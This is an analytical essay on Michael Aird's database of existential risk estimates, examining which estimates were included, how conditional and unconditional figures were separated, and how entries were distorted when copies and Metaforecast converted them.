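| Ord's comparison with "Russian roulette with two bullets" | Perhaps a "somewhat poetic" illustration |

Most of these decisions are reasonable individually, but it is harder to find a rule that would produce all of them and also the entries on the main sheet. Aird left out the whiteboard because he did not know how seriously the staff meant it. Yet he entered about 5% for Shah, noting that this was his own interpretation of comments Shah may not have meant very literally. He left out Gleave's figure because the event was unclear, but the event in Armstrong's row is unclear too. Aird evidently saw the difficulty. He entered a claim by 80,000 Hours that $100 billion might reduce extinction risk by one percentage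 point, but wrote next to it that he did not know where the number lies between a "genuine guess" and a pure illustration.

The survey of the public shows that it also mattered who gave the number. Its 5% answers a clear question with a clear time horizon, and comes from 30 times as many people as took part in the 2008 survey. Aird wondered whether he should include another survey of the public after all. Leaving such surveys out can be defended, since most respondents have probably never thought about the question, but then "every estimate I could find" is not quite the rule. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird added one more limit, saying that the database would include any estimate within its scope that he knew of and that was not too private to share.

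The unwritten rule seems to have been to include any shareable number for an existential-level outcome from someone with some connection to the subject, unless the person had probably not meant it as an estimate. Aird had to judge case by case whether a number was meant as one. Doubts about a number's quality went in the notes and were not grounds for leaving it out.

### The note about the Stern Review

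The best-known omission is Stern's 0.1% a year. Below the rows on total risk in the May 2020 copy, someone declines to report the figure "as it was not actually meant as an estimate". The line is unsigned, so Aird may not have written it.

Several things suggest that he did. The note is in the first person, like his others. He also knew the 2018 forum thread *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, since he cites a comment from it elsewhere in the spreadsheet, and Beard makes the same argument at length in that thread. Beard adds that 0.1% was the highest extinction risk Stern could propose without seeming alarmist. With a British death rate of about 0.8% a year, that figure would still mean that more than a tenth of a person's risk of dying in the near future came from human extinction.

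On the other hand, the note is directly above a mean and a median for total risk, and anyone who calculated them would want to explain a missing figure. The calculation uses five columns that appear only in this part of the copy: the number of years, the probability, the rates per year and per century, and a "Subjective Quality Weighting". Aird's introduction does not mention these columns, so someone else may have added both the columns and the note. Stern is also missing from Aird's own list of omitted sources.

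The decision fits Aird's policy, whoever made it, and *xrisk questions* also has no entry for Stern among its rows on total risk. Beard supplied the best argument for leaving the figure out, but then helped write a review that included it. Including Stern's figure, which comes to 9.5% per century, would have made little difference to the averages. The mean risk per century in the copy would have fallen from 18.2% to 17.2%.

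### Can weak estimates swamp better ones?

The day after Aird published the database, his colleague David Kristoffersson praised it in the comments on *Database of existential risk estimates* but warned that more estimates could be bad if poor ones "swamp out" better ones. Aird tentatively agreed. He had argued that seeing many estimates would make readers anchor less on any single one, and both effects could occur at once.

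The nine rows on AI in the May 2020 copy give a rough test. Four come from surveys, a report and a book, and five from interviews, comments and a forum post. The table below uses 5% for Pamlin and Armstrong's 0–10% and 40% for Armstrong's three figures.

| Rows on AI | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four formal sources | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Five informal sources | 0.05% | 10% | 50% |
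| All nine | 0.05% | 5% | 50% |

Adding the informal sources does not change the median, but it widens the range so that the highest estimate is 1,000 times the lowest. A reader who saw only the formal sources would think that people who had considered the question broadly agreed. Aird wanted to make the disagreement visible, and he could not have done so without including offhand remarks. However, the rows do not all describe the same event, so some of the spread is not real disagreement, and the median is not a good estimate of anything in particular.

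The averages for total risk are less reassuring. The mean of 18.2% comes from the eight rows with a usable probability and time horizon. One of them is Rees's "no better than fifty-fifty", which the copy converts to 51% per century. Without it, the mean falls to 13.5%, while the median falls only from 17.6% to 17.0%. Rees's estimate distorts the mean because it is about the survival of "our present civilization", which could end without an existential catastrophe. A rule against informal sources would not have excluded it, because Rees gave the figure in a book and Beard and colleagues list it.

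The copy has a column for weighting the estimates by quality, which seems an obvious way to answer Kristoffersson. Rees, Ord and most others get a weight of 1, Metaculus gets 3, and the 2008 survey gets 10, but the mean ignores these weights. If it used them, the survey would account for more than half of the total weight (10 of 19 points), which would restore the anchor that Aird set out to weaken. Whoever chose the weights may have wanted to give more influence to estimates from several people, which is sensible in general.

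A more serious objection to Aird's argument is that anchors cancel out only if they are independent. His front sheet warns that they probably are not, because many of the estimators had seen each other's figures or worked together. Suppose that n estimates each have an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

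If ρ is 0.5, the average of 70 estimates has a variance of about 0.51σ², slightly more than the 0.5σ² for the average of two independent estimates. The true correlation is unknown, but with any substantial correlation the seventieth estimate barely reduces the variance. Averaging would not reduce a bias that all the estimators share, such as unusual pessimism among people who choose to work on these risks. Aird suggested that people who make new estimates should say which earlier ones they had seen, but the database has no column for this.

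Excluding weak estimates would not have solved the problem either, because Beard and colleagues found that researchers often kept citing claims based on poor methods even when sounder estimates existed. People were evidently choosing figures because they were familiar, and a list that puts the alternatives next to the familiar figure gives them a chance to choose a better one. In February 2021, for example, Risto Uuk, who was writing about existential risks for a think tank at the Estonian parliament, told Aird that the database had led him to sources he had not seen before.

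The case for including weak estimates is therefore fairly good, provided that readers can tell which ones are weak. The database makes this needlessly hard, because Christiano's "random number" and a survey median appear in the same column in the same form, and only the notes explain the difference. Aird himself wrote in 2021 that the database could cause hedge drift. *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, an unsigned set of slides about a later database of nuclear risks, apparently also by Aird, lists "giving lower-quality sources equal weight" among the common problems with such collections. It also mentions a risk to the compiler's reputation, since critics might accuse such a project of taking seriously the off-the-cuff forecasts of "random bloggers and cranks".

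## How the community database separated conditional from unconditional estimates

The main sheet of Aird's spreadsheet is for unconditional estimates of existential-level outcomes, the second is for conditional ones, and the third is for outcomes that Aird considered less extreme. Aird separated the conditional estimates instead of relying on notes because readers can overlook a note, and without the condition they may misunderstand the number.

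On the main sheet, Aird uses nuclear war to explain which estimates belong there. The sheet is meant to include the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe, but not the chance that a nuclear war will happen or the chance that one would cause an existential catastrophe if it happened. He writes that he is "mostly trying" to follow this rule. In the May 2020 copy, the main sheet has more than 60 rows and the conditional sheet has six, four on AI and two on nuclear war.

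### The arithmetic that connects the sheets

The formula in the first section that splits P(E) in two works for any event B that might lead to an existential catastrophe A:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

In Aird's scheme, P(A) belongs on the main sheet, P(A | B) on the conditional sheet and P(B) usually on the third.

The second term is zero if A cannot happen without B. That holds by definition when A means "an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war" and B is a nuclear war, so the risk is P(B) × P(A | B). One can also drop the term as an approximation when it is much smaller than the first.

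For total risk it is usually too large to drop. Toby Ord guessed that about a tenth of his one-in-six total risk would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other in the next hundred years. That leaves a 15% risk without such a war. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a great-power war is one in three. For the total to come to 16.7%, the risk given a war must then be 20%:

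1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 15% = 6.7% + 10% = 16.7%

Someone who multiplied only the first two numbers would get 6.7% and miss most of the risk.

The formula also shows that if B is almost certain, P(A) and P(A | B) are almost equal, so it matters little which sheet an estimate is on. Aird put the 18% from Müller and Bostrom's survey on the conditional sheet because it assumes that human-level machine intelligence will exist. The 5% from Grace and colleagues' survey is on the main sheet, although the row describes it as the chance of an extremely bad long-run impact "from" high-level machine intelligence. This wording suggests that the 5% is also conditional on such AI existing. If so, it is on the wrong sheet, but that would hardly mislead a reader who expects such AI to arrive eventually.

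### Six figures from Ord

Besides his one in ten for unaligned AI, Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about one in a thousand. He split both into two steps in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast:

- nuclear war: 5% × 2% = 0.1%
- unaligned AI: 50% × 20% = 10%

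Aird entered all six numbers, two on each sheet.

| What Ord estimated | Figure | Sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war in the next century | 5% | Less extreme outcomes |
| Such a war ends humanity's potential, if it happens | 2% | Conditional |
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 | 0.1% | Unconditional |
| Something more intelligent than humanity this century | 50% | Less extreme outcomes |
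| Humanity loses control of its future, if that happens | 20% | Conditional |
| Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | 10% | Unconditional |

The two steps rest on different evidence. The 5% is based mainly on geopolitics. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the 2% is low because even the scientists who work on nuclear winter do not suggest that it would kill everyone, and because it is hard to see why industrial society would collapse in New Zealand. The 2% mostly reflects a worry about effects that nobody has modelled. For AI, Ord based the 50% on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys of experts and the public, which gave about the same figure. He based the 20% on how hard the people working on AI alignment were finding the problem.

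A reader who disagrees with one of Ord's estimates can therefore replace it and keep the other. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century, but accepts Ord's conditional estimate of 20%, gets an unconditional estimate of 18% instead of 10%. Aird cautions in the notes that the 20% may apply only if the transition happens within the next hundred years, and that Ord might give a different figure for a later one.

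The steps are less useful for checking the totals, because Ord seems to have started from the totals. He gave the one in a thousand first and then said how he would "break it down". He introduced the 50% and 20% as a way to look at "my 10%", so it is no surprise that they multiply to exactly 10%. The AI calculation also excludes catastrophes caused by unaligned AI less intelligent than humanity. That fits Ord's argument, in which the danger comes from humans losing the position that their intelligence gave them, but other people's estimates may include such cases.

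The other row on nuclear war on the conditional sheet is harder to classify. Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 paper on nuclear winter, put the probability of a human population of zero "resulting from" the paper's scenario of 150 million tonnes of soot at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Aird thinks Oman meant the chance of extinction if that scenario came about, but is not sure. If Aird is right, using Ord's 5% as a rough chance of such a war gives an unconditional risk of between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 200,000. If Oman had already allowed for the chance of the war, the risk would be 20 times higher. Aird's reading is more natural, because modelling a scenario's effects helps a researcher judge what would follow from it but gives them no special insight into whether it will happen.

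### When the compiler multiplies

Ord stated both probabilities and their product. Aird multiplied the probabilities himself to get McIntyre's 0.6–6% and Duda's 0.1–2%, but the estimator column lists McIntyre and Duda.

There is a case for including estimates derived by multiplying a person's stated figures. Anyone who believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening, and that it would reduce humanity's future potential by 30%, is committed to an expected loss of 3% from that event, even if they never calculated it. Leaving the derived estimate out would exclude their view only because they hadn't multiplied the two numbers themselves.

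But the commitment holds only if both steps come from the same person, the second step assumes exactly the event that the first describes, and the time horizon is clear. Multiplying Ord's 50% by the 18% from Müller and Bostrom's survey gives 9%, which seems to confirm Ord's 10% but is nobody's estimate. McIntyre's figures meet the first condition, but their time horizon is unclear. He wrote "200 years", which Aird suspects is a typing error because 80,000 Hours usually discusses the next 100 years or the 21st century. If McIntyre did mean 200 years, the risk per century is only about half as large. Aird also says he may have misread both authors, so it is uncertain whether the second condition is met.

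People also do not always accept what follows from their own numbers. McIntyre, if shown the 6% result, might have agreed with it, or might have decided that 20% was too high for the war or 30% too high for the damage. Unlike McIntyre, Ord had the chance to make that kind of adjustment before publishing.

The database already has a better way to credit such figures. One row on nuclear war comes from a model by Dave Denkenberger, who multiplied a yearly probability of nuclear war, based on work by Barrett and colleagues, by the damage such a war would do to humanity's long-term future. He took the damage figure from a survey he sent to 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including himself. The result was a loss of about 0.29% a year. Anders Sandberg changed the model and got about 0.051%, and that row lists the estimator as "Anders Sandberg, adapting Denkenberger's model". By the same convention,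 the 0.6–6% should have been credited to "Michael Aird, adapting McIntyre's figures".

The label on Denkenberger's result in the model is also misleading. It describes the result as the reduction in far-future potential "from full scale nuclear war", which sounds like the damage if the war happens. Aird points out that the wording should probably be "from the risk of" a war, because the figure already accounts for the chance that no war happens. A reader who took the label literally would think Denkenberger expected a full-scale nuclear war to do almost no lasting harm.

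Recording only the product hides where people disagree. Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war is between a sixth and a sixtieth of the figure for McIntyre. Their estimates for the war are compatible, since Ord's 5% is within McIntyre's 2–20%. Most of the gap comes from the second step, which McIntyre puts at 30% and Ord at 2%. The comparison is rough because McIntyre wrote of a "significant" war and Ord of a full-scale one. Ord's two steps have separate rows, but McIntyre's appear only in a note, so a reader comparing views on the damage in the conditional sheet would find Ord and Oman but not McIntyre.

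Aird left out some estimates that he could calculate. He understood McIntyre to say that a "major effort" could recover 30% of the lost potential, and Duda to say the same with 50%. He calculated the effect of both figures, and McIntyre's raised humanity's expected potential from 94–99.4% of what it would be without the risk to 95.8–99.58%. He left the results out partly because he did not know what would count as a major effort. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher, gave a 10% chance that AI safety is as hard as its most pessimistic researchers suggest, in which case "there's probably nothing we can do". This comes close to an estimate of existential risk, but it is on the third sheet as a view about the difficulty of the problem. Gleave put no number on "probably", so Aird had nothing to multiply the 10% by.

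### Rohin Shah's three figures

Three rows on AI come from Rohin Shah, and they differ mainly in their conditions:

| Condition | Chance of existential catastrophe | Sheet |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 5% | Unconditional |
| No additional intervention by longtermists | about 10% | Conditional |
| Discontinuous takeoff | about 70% | Conditional |

Longtermists are people who give high priority to humanity's long-term future. A discontinuous takeoff is a sudden jump in AI ability, for example from below human level to far above it within a week. All three figures cover only catastrophes in which AI works against humans in pursuit of its own goals. (Shah later revised the first two.)

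The 10% estimate traces back to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), in which the interviewer, Asya Bergal, asked how likely it was that things would go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90% and, after some hesitation, settled on about 90%. Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019) reported this as a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. The summary by AI Impacts describes a narrower outcome, that AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" even if current longtermists do nothing more.

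In the comments on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a reader complained that three different claims had been given the same number. Shah answered that the narrowest wording was the best. Aird kept the narrow cause but widened the outcome from extinction to existential catastrophe. This is defensible because Shah later said in the thread that, for consistency, the chance of other existential-level outcomes from this cause also could be no more than 10%. Aird was less sure about the condition, and wrote that it might be no intervention by longtermists at all rather than no additional intervention. The difference is considerable because people had already been working on the problem for years by 2019.

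The 5% and 10% together imply that Shah expected longtermists' further work to halve the risk. But he also wrote that he might have said 80% or 95% instead of 90% at another time of day or in response to slightly different words. That puts the conditional risk anywhere from 5% to 20%, and at 5% the work would make no difference. The 5% estimate is also only Aird's interpretation of Shah's remarks. The comparison between the two rows is the most useful thing about them, but it is therefore less reliable than either number.

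Shah was even less sure of the 70%. In the interview he said "70% of doom or something, maybe more", and that he endorsed this figure even less than most because he did not know what such a world would look like. Still, it fits with the others. If d is the probability of a discontinuous takeoff and r is the risk without one, both with no additional intervention, then

10% = d × 70% + (1 − d) × r

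Since r cannot be negative, d can be at most 10/70, or about 14%. Shah did think a gradual takeoff was much more likely. For a reader who gives a sudden jump a 50% chance, Shah's conditional figure would imply a total risk of at least 35%. Most of Shah's optimism therefore depends on his view of the takeoff, which the main sheet alone would not show. The calculation assumes that the 70% also excludes additional work by longtermists, which the context of the interview suggests but the row does not mention.

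The 5% has another limitation that no sheet covers: according to Aird's note, it was Shah's opinion before he took other people's views into account. This limits the evidence Shah used but doesn't set a condition about the future, so Aird was right not to move the figure to the conditional sheet. But an unconditional estimate is supposed to include everything the estimator expects, and this one leaves out what Shah would have concluded from many of his colleagues being more worried.

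### One in six or one in three?

Ord's one in six is fully unconditional because it allows for the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers become more obvious. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he put the risk at about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these dangers. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets, and said we would probably remove one and could remove both if we "really got our act together".

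In the May 2020 copy, the row for the one in six does not mention the expected response. Aird quoted the book's passage on it only in his list of omitted statements. Omitting that passage was reasonable, because the book says only that the estimates would have been "substantially higher" under business as usual. But in the interview, Ord explicitly gave one in three as his best guess for that case, and Aird had already taken several other figures from that interview. Aird later added a row for the one in three to the conditional sheet and mentioned the expected response in the note on the one in six.

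Ord preferred the unconditional figure because a probability normally means the chance that something will actually happen, and because business as usual is hard to define. It could mean that efforts to reduce the risk stay at today's level or that they keep growing at today's rate, which could lead to very different outcomes over a century. He admitted that including humanity's response is awkward, because an author then has to predict whether people will follow the author's own advice. If *The Precipice* persuades more people than Ord expected, his estimate of one in six will have been too high.

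This makes it risky to compare rows even within the main sheet. Beard and colleagues generally assumed business as usual for the estimates in their appendix, many of which Aird copied. If the estimators did mean business as usual, the copied rows belong on the conditional sheet and should be compared with Ord's figure of one in three; otherwise, they are in the right place. In most cases, readers cannot tell from the original sources which is true. On the front sheet of the 2023 version, Aird still warns that it is often hard to tell "what other conditions are perhaps being assumed".

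### Do unconditional estimates help anyone decide?

One reader who commented on *Database of existential risk estimates* welcomed the conditional sheet and added that unconditional estimates are arguably "not directly decision-relevant". A person deciding whether to work on a risk needs to know what difference the work would make, which a single forecast of what will happen does not show.

Aird partly agreed. He wrote that, if accuracy were equal, the most useful estimates would come in pairs, such as the total risk if the effective altruism community does nothing about it and the total risk if a decent fraction of its members devote their careers to it. But he said he would still act differently if he learned that AI posed 100 times the risk of engineered pandemics rather than the reverse. The reader replied that this belief matters only because it also changes one's view of what would happen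 without further effort.

The reader then gave the example of Alice telling Bob that there is a 5% chance that everyone will die because of X. If the estimate is unconditional, it already accounts for whatever Bob and everyone else will do about X, so Bob can either accept the 5% as fate or decide that Alice is a crackpot. If Alice says instead that there is a 10% chance "if humanity won't take X seriously", Bob is more likely to think about what to do.

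Aird answered that Alice could say she expects a 5% risk, but that it would fall to 1% if people took X somewhat more seriously than she expects, and to less than 0.1% if they took it as seriously as they should. He also pointed out that a 10% risk if humanity ignores X is compatible with a 10% risk if it tries very hard. Bob therefore needs a second number whether Alice gives him a conditional or an unconditional estimate. The exchange ended with the suggestion that the disagreement might depend on how many people in Bob's position would talk themselves into dismissing an unconditional estimate.

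Aird is mostly right on the narrower question of how decision-makers can use the estimates. An unconditional estimate sets an upper limit on how much unexpected extra effort can reduce a risk, because no risk can fall below zero. On Ord's figures, more work on asteroids and comets than he expects could lower existential risk by at most one in a million, and more work on AI by at most one in ten. That is a good reason to look at AI first, even before anyone has estimated how much of the AI risk people could remove.

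The limit does not apply to effort that the estimator has already counted. If every longtermist decided that Shah's 5% was low enough to work on something else, the risk would rise to 10% by Shah's own figures. The unconditional estimate understates what is at stake for longtermists because it already includes the effect of the work they are deciding whether to do. The objection in the comments is therefore strongest for the people most likely to consult the database.

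A few rows on the main sheet already give estimates of the kind of difference that Aird called most useful. Paul Christiano guessed that one additional person working on a certain part of AI safety could easily improve the expected value of the future by about one in 20,000, and that "really nailing" this part could improve it by 5%. He described these numbers as made up, along with his 10% for the total loss. The one in 20,000 would be more useful to someone choosing a career than any other figure on the sheet, but there is no reason to trust it.

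Conditional estimates have another use, which the commenters did not discuss. Froolow (2022), in *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*, was planning an analysis of uncertainty in predictions of AI catastrophe. Froolow had found that people mostly predicted when AI would arrive and how likely it was to be catastrophic if it did, with few numbers for the steps in between, such as how long people could contain a misaligned system. The database had many estimates of such steps. A model could chain them together:

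P(B₁ and B₂ and A) = P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × P(A | B₁ and B₂)

However, each probability has to assume all the steps before it, and the people in the database were not answering such a sequence of questions. For example, Buck Shlegeris gave a 30% chance that good alignment techniques would be ready by the time they matter. To continue the sequence, a modeller would need the risk of catastrophe with those techniques and the risk without them, and the May 2020 copy has neither. Shah's 70% is the closest to the risk without them, but it is conditional on the speed of the takeoff, so the modeller would have to guess what Shah had assumed about the techniques.

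## How entries changed when the database was copied and converted, 2020–2023

The estimates in Aird's database need a common form before anyone can compare or combine them, because the rows on total risk cover periods from one year to more than 5,000 years, and many entries are ranges or limits instead of single numbers. In 2020 and 2021 at least two other people or groups converted the entries, and Aird did something similar in a later collection of nuclear estimates.

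### Who made the annotated copy?

The copy of 20 May 2020 still has Aird's heading and introduction. Someone who left no name added five columns of calculations and quality weights to its rows on total risk.

The most likely candidate is Michael Dickens, who wanted to know how quickly philanthropists should spend their money. He needed a yearly probability of extinction because money saved for the future is useless if humanity dies out. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), Dickens wrote that the estimates in Aird's database on 19 June 2020 had a median of 0.13% a year and a mean of 0.20%. He referred readers to "my copy of the sheet" for the calculations.

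The annotated copy has slightly different figures, 0.19% and 0.22%, but Dickens had excluded the 2008 survey, which he cited separately. Removing the survey from the copy and adding a 3% risk over 100 years from Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, which the copy lists but does not convert, gives 0.13% and 0.20%. However, Dickens's highest yearly figure is 0.26%, which is what the survey's 19% comes to over the 80 years from 2020, whereas the copy counts 92 years from 2008.

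So Dickens may have made this copy and kept working on it, or two people may have had the same idea. If Dickens made it, he may also have written the unsigned note about Stern's 0.1%, since his essay is about discount rates.

### Converting every estimate to a century

Suppose that an estimator gives a probability p for a catastrophe within n years, and that the risk is the same every year. The chance of getting through all n years is then (1 − annual risk)^n, which must equal 1 − p. Solving for the annual risk, and then extending it to 100 years, gives

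annual risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

century risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(100/n)

For the 2008 survey, p is 19% and n is 92, the number of years from 2008 to 2100:

1 − 0.81^(1/92) = 0.23% a year

1 − 0.81^(100/92) = 20.47% a century

The copy has results for eight rows, including estimates by the philosopher Will MacAskill and by Willard Wells, who wrote a 2009 book on how long humanity will survive.

| Estimator | Probability used | Years | Risk per year | Risk per century |
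|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 17% | 100 | 0.19% | 17.00% |
| 2008 survey | 19% | 92 | 0.23% | 20.47% |
| MacAskill | 1% | 80 | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Leslie | 30% | 500 | 0.07% | 6.89% |
| Rees | 50% | 97 | 0.71% | 51.06% |
| Metaculus users | 1% | 80 | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Wells | 0.35% | 1 | 0.35% | 29.57% |
| Simpson | 0.2% | 1 | 0.20% | 18.14% |

Converting the estimates to risk over a century is well worth doing because it changes how they rank. Leslie's estimate looks higher than Ord's in the original database, but it is less than half of Ord's after conversion. Wells's estimate, which originally looks lower than MacAskill's, becomes the second highest in the table.

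Converting risk over a century to a yearly rate is easy to get wrong. In the forum thread *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, someone answering for Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate, converted Ord's one in six to a yearly rate. The first version of the answer gave 0.2 instead of 0.2%, and the person asking thought the rate should be 2%. At 2% a year, the risk over a century would be 87%.

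### What a constant annual risk assumes

Some of the estimators did not expect the risk to stay the same. Besides Ord's one in six, the copy lists his estimate of a 50% chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential. At a constant risk of one in six per century, the chance of survival would fall below 50% in less than four centuries, so Ord must expect the risk to fall a great deal if humanity gets through this century.

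Converting estimates to a 100-year risk doesn't affect Ord's row, which already covers 100 years. But Leslie's 30% over five centuries is compatible with any risk from 0% to 30% in the first century, depending on when he thought the danger would come. The converted figure of 6.89% assumes that the risk is the same in each century.

The eight figures also cover different 100-year periods. The survey's participants estimated the risk up to 2100, and the conversion extends their estimate to 2108. A reader in 2020 would probably have preferred the risk for the 80 years left until 2100. Under the same assumption of constant risk, that figure is 16.7%, which is lower than the original 19% because 12 years had already passed safely.

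Dickens and Aird discussed the assumption in the comments on *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*. Dickens had calculated that at a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years. For another 200,000 years, about as long as humans have existed, the chance would be 1 in 10^174. He did not believe anyone could be so confident about anything.

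Aird replied that applying any fixed risk for long enough produces a tiny number, and suggested comparing the rates instead. Natural causes probably give an extinction risk below 1 in 87,000 a year, so a total risk of 1 in 500 a year would mean that people had raised it by a factor of at least 174, which is a strong claim but not absurd. Aird's comparison is the better test of whether 0.2% is plausible today, but Dickens's calculation is a good reason to doubt that such a rate could continue for thousands of years. The formulas are therefore fairly safe for converting estimates that cover 80 or 92 years to 100 years, but much less safe for converting a five-century estimate to a single century.

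### The average and the rows missing from it

The mean of the eight estimates for the century in the copy is 18.20%, from a total of 145.63%. The median is 17.57%, halfway between Ord's 17.00% and Simpson's 18.14%. Martin Rees's estimate of even odds that present civilisation survives the century accounts for more than a third of the mean, which is 13.5% without it.

Without Rees, the rows still cover two kinds of event. Five are about extinction and have a mean of 15.3%, while the rows from Ord and MacAskill are about existential catastrophe and have a mean of 9.1%. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than existential catastrophe as a whole. The mean for extinction is higher because the estimates are from different people. Dickens used the database's figures as extinction rates, and Aird pointed out to him that several were about something broader.

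Four of the 12 rows on total risk have a question mark for the number of years, and three of these produced spreadsheet errors. Nick Bostrom's entry, "probably at or above 25%", was rightly left out, because it has no time horizon and the formula needs a number of years. A 25% risk spread over 100 years is 25% a century, but spread over 1,000 years it is less than 3% a century.

The other two errors were avoidable. Todd's estimate, "probably at or above 3%", is for "the next century", so its n is 100. Richard Gott's row gives 5% for two possibilities together, that humanity ends within 5,100 years or lasts beyond 7.8 million. The first accounts for half of this, and 2.5% over 5,100 years is about 0.05% a century. If one adds both rows, the mean falls from 18.2% to 14.9% and the median from 17.6% to about 12%. The median barely moved when Rees was removed, but it depends heavily on which low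 estimates are included. (The fourth row, Ord's 50% for fulfilling humanity's potential, is about a good outcome and does not belong in the average.)

The copy's mean ignores the quality weights. Applying them would give 17.5%, which is close to the unweighted result only because the weights' effects happen to nearly cancel out. Giving the 2008 survey more weight raises the mean, while giving Rees less and Metaculus more lowers it.

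CSER advises researchers to check carefully how estimates might affect one another before combining them, because estimators use different methods and evidence, work for different purposes, and often fail to separate a hazard from people's vulnerability to it. It also recommends caution when presenting such numbers in public, because they are easy to sensationalise. The 18.20% is an example of what this advice is meant to prevent, since it is given to two decimal places but changes by several percentage points with each reasonable decision about a single row.

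### Metaforecast's yes/no forecasts

Metaforecast is a search tool for forecasts from many websites, including prediction markets. When Nuño Sempere and Ozzie Gooen announced it in *Introducing Metaforecast* (2021), it covered about 2,100 open questions, more than half from Metaculus. Their list of sources, dated 7 March 2021, does not include Aird's database, but they said they might later "hunt for probabilistic claims in books, Twitter, and other places", as Aird had already done for existential risk. *Daily commit* (Sempere 2021), a record of changes to the site's data, shows that Aird's entries were in the data by 16 March, under the platform name "X-risk estimates".

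Each entry became a question with two answers, "Yes" and "No", whose probabilities add up to 100%. This format suits a prediction market, where each question eventually gets an answer. It does not suit Paul Christiano's estimate of how much the risk from AI reduces the expected value of the future, because that is an amount and cannot turn out to be true or false. The meaning of "Yes" also varies, since it means disaster in some entries but in Rees's it means that civilisation survives the century.

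Time horizons also became harder to compare. Simpson's 0.2% is for a single year, but the converted data records it only as a "Yes" at 0.2%, in the same format as MacAskill's 1% for the whole century. A reader who sorted the forecasts by probability would rank Simpson's below MacAskill's, although the annotated copy lists Simpson's risk as more than 14 times as high.

The format also required one number for every entry, even where Aird had recorded a range or several alternatives.

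| Estimator | Entry in Aird's database | "Yes" in the converted data |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Median 1%, mean 8% | 8% |
| Armstrong, 2014 | 50, 40 or 33% | 40% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 5–30% | 17.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.1–1% | 5.5% |
| Christiano | about 10% | 1% |
| Tallinn | 33–50% | 4,150% |

Sempere and Gooen apparently used the midpoint for most ranges, as with Armstrong's 17.5%. The last three rows have misplaced decimal points. The midpoint of Garfinkel's range is 0.55%, and the midpoint of Tallinn's is 41.5%. Tallinn's "No" has a probability of minus 4,050% in the converted data. It is unclear whether visitors to the site saw this figure, which is obviously wrong. The errors for Garfinkel and Christiano are worse because the results look reasonable. They make Garfinkel seem more than five times as worried as Christiano, although the top of Garfinkel's original range is a tenth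 of Christiano's original figure.

Even without errors, a midpoint is a poor summary of a range that covers several powers of ten, because it is always about half of the upper end, however low the lower end is. There was also more than one reasonable choice for Metaculus. The annotated copy used the median of 1% from the same cell in which Sempere and Gooen found the mean of 8%. If the copy had used 8%, its average for total risk would have been 19.3%.

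Metaforecast also has a rating of one to five stars, meant to show how reputable a forecast is. According to *Introducing Metaforecast*, volunteers who knew the platforms helped to set the rating, which depends on the platform, the number of forecasts and, for markets, the money available for trading. Aird's entries all got two stars, including those for Christiano's "random number" and the 2008 survey. A betting market on PredictIt also got two. An open Metaculus question with more than 300 forecasts got four stars, while the Metaculus result that Aird had copied in July 2019 got two. Aird's collection was rated as a whole, so readers could not use the stars to tell its stronger entries from its weaker ones.

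Each imported description starts with "Actual estimate:", followed by Aird's original wording and usually his notes, so a careful reader could catch the errors above. Ord's one in three is described as the risk "with business as usual (which Ord doesn't expect us to do)". Moving the condition into the title was a good decision, since conditional and unconditional estimates were no longer on separate sheets.

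Comparing the two conversions also helps locate older mistakes. Both give an upper limit for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate that is a hundred times too high. The conversions were made separately, so the error was probably already in Aird's spreadsheet or the appendix he used. Both also record Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01% estimate of the risk from synthetic biology as 0.0001%. The wrong figure is the same as their estimate for a global pandemic in the row above, so somebody may have copied it down by accident.

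A reader commenting on *Database of existential risk estimates* suggested that Aird look for new entries with a tool that searches Metaforecast, and sent him the first 120 results for "existential risk". Aird answered that most were either already in his database or not very relevant. Some were probably in both places because Metaforecast had copied them from his database. A compiler who did not know this could easily have counted them as separate estimates.

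### How Leslie's limit became a forecast

In another comment on *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird wrote that he would discuss hedge drift if he rewrote the post, because the database draws more attention to the numbers than to people's exact wording and, especially, the context. John Leslie's estimate underwent this drift in three steps.

| Version | Leslie's estimate |
|---|---|
| Book, 1996 | Chance of surviving five centuries "perhaps as high as 70 percent" |
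| Aird's database | Risk of extinction "at or above 30%" |
| Annotated copy | 30%, or 6.89% per century |
| Metaforecast | Yes 30%, No 70% |

Aird dropped the "perhaps" but kept the limit. Both conversions then dropped the limit, because a formula requires a number and a yes/no question a probability. The last row lists Leslie's 70% as a plain forecast, although he had offered it as the highest chance he would consider. The annotated copy also adds two decimal places to his estimate.

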